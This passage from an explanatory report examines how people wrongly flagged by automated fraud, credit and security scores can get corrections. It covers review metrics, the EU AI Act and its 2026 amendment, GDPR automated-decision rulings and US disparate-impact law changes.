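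A state review later examined 62,784 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made on its own, 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but human involvement appears to have reduced errors without preventing nearly enough of them.

### What a working correction process needs

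These failures show that to clear her name, an innocent person needs to receive a notice, before the penalty, telling her that a system flagged her. Police gave no such notice to the drivers they stopped on Border Patrol's advice.

The notice has to give reasons specific to her, such as "Your employer reported A$26,000 for the year, and we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 of it in the first fortnight of March". She can then see what to dispute and which payslip would settle it, which she could not do if the notice said only "Your records do not match". She also needs access to the data, including records from employers and other agencies, because an error may be in a file she has never seen.

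A person misjudged through over-generalisation may have no errors in their records, so they also need a way to add facts that the model never had. A parcel courier can explain why he carries cash, or a military family why it moves often, but the explanation helps only if the reviewer is allowed to consider it.

Institutions should normally finish the review before imposing a penalty. Real fraudsters then keep the money for longer, and the agency may never recover all of it. But about six in ten of the Child Benefit claimants whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible, and a later refund cannot always repair the damage to a family that has missed its rent. Some flags require immediate action, such as when a bank suspects that a card is stolen and has to block it at once. The bank should then check very quickly whether the suspicion was right.

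Reviewers must have the authority and time to overrule the system. Managers can undermine this authority, for example by requiring a written justification for clearing someone but not for confirming a flag. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

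Finally, the correction has to reach every system that copied the flag, which is possible only if the agency records who received it. It also has to reach the model's training data, where a cleared person may otherwise remain labelled as a fraudster and raise the scores of people who resemble her. If many people win appeals for the same reason, as they did at the Australian tribunal, the agency should reopen similar cases without waiting for more appeals.

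### Measuring whether review works

The *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed flags that reviewers reverse, is hard to interpret alone. A rate of 2 per cent may mean that the flags are excellent or that reviewers approve nearly all of them regardless. The agency can find out which by mixing in old cases whose correct answer it knows, including some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many mistakes reviewers catch in each group. This works for facts such as income, but less well for judgements of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that when there is no agreed right answer about fairness, it is hard to tell whether the system unduly swayed a reviewer.

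Appeals are an even worse measure of how many decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency penalises 1,000 people, 600 of them wrongly. Only 50 appeal, and 40 of them win. The agency could announce that it reversed just 4 per cent of its decisions, although 60 per cent were wrong. People may not appeal because they never saw the notice, cannot find old payslips, fear a larger penalty or find it cheaper to pay. The 80 per cent success rate among those who appealed is also unrepresentative, since people with strong evidence are more likely to try. Rechecking a random sample of the other 950 cases would give a far better estimate. If 59 out of 100 proved wrong, the agency could expect about 560 undiscovered mistakes among the 950.

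*Time to clearance* should run from the day the penalty starts to the day the last copy of the flag disappears. An average over closed cases makes a slow agency look fast because it omits people who are still waiting. If 80 people clear their names within a month and 20 have been waiting for two years, the average for closed cases is under a month. The agency should therefore report how many cases remain open, how old they are, and whether some groups wait longer than others.

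## What the law requires of the scorer

The law requires only some of the safeguards that a good correction process needs. An agency's or lender's duties depend on where it operates, what the score is for and how heavily its staff rely on the score. Several of the rules changed in 2026.

### May the system be used?

The EU's AI Act bans selling or using an AI system that predicts a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*. The law firm Wiggin quotes an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a police system that predicts crime from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

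The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police may still use a score to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, a probation officer can consult a reoffending score because the offender has already been convicted. Adding a token fact to a profile does not avoid the ban, since any extra element must be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines also exclude from the ban predictions about places, such as PredPol's, and about administrative offences, which may include many breaches of benefit rules. But the ban may cover a bank that is legally required to profile its customers for money laundering.

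FPF knew of no enforcement action in the ban's first year. Older law has had more effect so far. An investigation found that OxRec, a reoffending score that Dutch probation staff used about 44,000 times a year, misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and breached privacy law. The Dutch justice ministry then told the probation service to fix OxRec or stop using it.

Many scores that fall outside the ban are "high-risk", meaning lawful but subject to duties. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, puts credit scores for consumer loans and mortgages in this class, including those a credit bureau calculates for other companies. The page also includes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler then takes over. For law enforcement, the Commission lists reoffending scores and software that flags social media users as possible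 extremists. It leaves out software that looks for suspicious patterns in bank transactions, unless the software also assesses the customer's personal characteristics. The credit class has an exception for detecting financial fraud, so an honest customer whose card is blocked may have less protection under the Act than one who is refused a loan.

Under the EU AI Act, the builder of a high-risk system must check the training data for bias, document how the system works, measure its accuracy and ensure a person can overrule it. The Act sets no maximum false positive rate. It also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a formula like Robodebt's income averaging.

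These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 came into force and postponed them, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the following dates for credit, welfare and police scores.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
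|---|---|
| First sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Private lender's system already in use by then | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Public authority's system already in use by then | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A lender could therefore avoid the duties for years by introducing a score before December 2027 and leaving its design alone. But scores go out of date, and the amendment does not settle whether retraining a model on new borrowers counts as a significant change. If retraining does count, lenders will have a reason to keep using old models that wrongly refuse more people.

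The United States has no comparable federal law on which scores an agency or lender may use.

### May the score decide?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions, whether or not they use AI. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the scorer relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

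The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 can apply to credit bureaus, which had argued that it did not concern them because they only supplied a number and the bank decided. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret.

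The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges relied on the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

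The judgment does not outlaw credit scores, and it gives no percentage for "strongly". Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with a low score. One refuses 970, while the other also looks at income and savings and refuses 550. The first clearly resembles the bank in the case, but the second probably doesn't. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that stops nearly every payment flagged by a contractor's model, even if an official signs each letter.

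The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026 according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), gives borrowers a further right. If a lender uses automated processing to help assess whether an applicant can repay, the applicant can request human intervention, according to a European Parliament summary. The lender must then explain the assessment, listen to the applicant's view and, if asked, review the decision. This covers cases that Article 22 misses, because the processing only has to be part of the assessment. The directive does not cover mortgages, and its effect depends on how each country has written it into national law.

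Britain has moved the other way. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general ban that had a few exceptions with permission subject to safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. A British lender can now normally refuse people by computer without fitting one of the old exceptions, but it must tell them about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter rules apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

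The change is meant to help businesses innovate, and applicants who object may get much the same review as before. But these safeguards mostly apply after the decision, so they do little for people who never object.

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required only that the risk score not be the determinative factor in a sentence.

### What must the person be told?

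A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract of about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the GDPR she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that the bureau had not provided it. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the CJEU what the bureau had to do to comply.

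The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, that the credit bureau must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the requirement that the explanation be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

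On the invented scale used earlier, a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 660. A useful explanation might read: "Your score was 648. Each of your four recent credit applications lowered it by 8 points, so with two fewer you would have scored 664." The applicant can then check whether she made four applications.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company can make this argument, but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. Austria could not keep a law that generally put trade secrets ahead of that right.

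Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally send an *adverse-action notice* within 30 days. The notice states the main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, such as "too many recent applications for credit"; saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

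American applicants receive the notice without asking for it, whereas CK had to go to court. But the notice doesn't have to show how close the applicant came to being accepted or what would have changed the result. Both systems are better at exposing errors than over-generalisation, because applicants, like Loomis, can check their own records but not those of the people they were compared with.

### Must unequal effects be justified?

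A claim of indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, has three steps. The claimant first identifies a neutral rule and shows that it disadvantages a protected group. The defendant then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate purpose. Finally, the court considers whether another rule would serve that purpose with less harm to the group. In the EU, the defendant has to prove that its rule is necessary, while under the usual American test the claimant has to prove that a better alternative exists.

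Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 from Black people and 8,000 from white people, and refuses everyone who has fewer than three credit accounts. The rule excludes 1,200 applicants, 10 per cent of whom would have defaulted, compared with 4 per cent of the other applicants. A claimant proposes accepting applicants the rule excludes if they have paid rent on time for a year. Of the 1,200, 700 have done so, and 4 per cent of those 700 would default.

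| | Lender's rule | Alternative with rent records |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused | 400 (20%) | 140 (7%) |
| White applicants refused | 800 (10%) | 360 (4.5%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 1,080 | 408 |

At the first step, the claimant shows that the rule refuses Black applicants twice as often as white ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. At the second, the lender shows that people with short files default more often. The claimant should win at the third step, because the alternative narrows the gap and the customers it adds are as reliable as the lender's others. If the 700 with good rent records had defaulted as often as the rest, the lender would probably have won. Its rule would still have turned away 1,080 people who would have repaid, but those refusals would have been legally justified.

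Such a claim requires data on each group's results, which lenders often do not have. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes some of this evidence easier to collect. It lets those who build or use AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. Users of high-risk systems do not have to do this. National equality bodies can also obtain the documents that the Act requires, through the authority that supervises the system.

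The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon it as far as the law allows. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the test from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already prevented private citizens from enforcing those rules.

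The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April, effective 21 July. For the first time in nearly 50 years, the bureau holds that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The requirement to send adverse-action notices was not among the major changes.

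The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarises the bureau's view that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The bureau also notes that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that judges may disagree with the bureau. Since 2024, federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

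On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the change. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such lawsuit. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in products that use AI, and that the old rule prohibited only practices with no legitimate business justification. The second argument is strong in a case like the rent example, where the lender can change its rule without losing money.

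The disparate-impact test still applies in part of federal law. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. Someone refused a mortgage can therefore use the test in federal court, but someone refused a car loan may have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the law.

States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She had alleged, among other things, that its scoring model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of the college each had attended. Scoring applicants by their college's average is a clear example of over-generalisation. The company denied wrongdoing.

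New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. The rule applies to home lending, housing and employment, and state officials have named credit history and minimum income requirements among the practices it covers. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association sued on 3 September 2026 to have the rule struck down. No judge had ruled when the article appeared the next day.

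The association complains that a claimant can rely on census figures instead of the lender's own applicants and doesn't have to show a large gap, while the lender must prove that no better alternative exists. It argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account in individual decisions, which federal law forbids. The lender in the rent example doesn't need to do that, because the alternative applies the same test to everybody and the lender looks at race only when it compares the two rules. But the association's worry is more reasonable if small gaps are enough for a claim, since almost any useful financial measure will differ somewhat between groups.

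### Innocent people without a claim

Discrimination law protects people only on certain grounds. The US equal-credit law covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights. The EU's directives on discrimination by sellers of goods and services cover only ethnic origin and sex, though many national laws go further. A parcel courier flagged for carrying cash, a reporter flagged for visiting conflict zones and a nurse flagged for having three credit cards have no discrimination claim on that basis alone.

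Such a person can sometimes rely on the protection given to a group they don't belong to. In 2015 the CJEU ruled on a case about an electricity company that had placed meters six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, because some residents had tampered with theirs. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination protected her too, since she suffered from the same measure. A solvent resident of a postcode that a lender avoids because of its ethnic make-up might use this argument, but a frequent mover or a cash user usually could not.

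Europe's Consumer Credit Directive is broader because it refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose open-ended list of forbidden grounds includes language, property and social origin. Lenders may still set different conditions if objective criteria justify them, and well-tested risk factors often do. Data protection law also helps people in unlisted groups, because anyone can ask for an explanation or correct a wrong record. Neither right prevents a lender from refusing someone based on an accurate record and a sound average.

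People flagged by security agencies may have less legal protection. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so a European agency could run a programme like SKYNET without meeting any of the Act's requirements. A system that serves both national security and ordinary policing must comply, but FPF notes that the Commission's guidelines do not explain how to distinguish the two. In the United States, the government has exempted parts of its Automated Targeting System records from the Privacy Act's right of access.

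Secrecy makes even a valid discrimination claim hard to bring. Suppose a border agency's patterns flag 3 per cent of innocent travellers from one ethnic group and 1 per cent of those from another. To prove this, a traveller would need the number of people screened, flagged and cleared in each group. Only the agency could have those figures, and it may never have collected them. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU required that passengers be able to understand enough about the screening to decide whether to sue. But a passenger whom officers only question for ten minutes may never learn that a pattern match prompted the questions.
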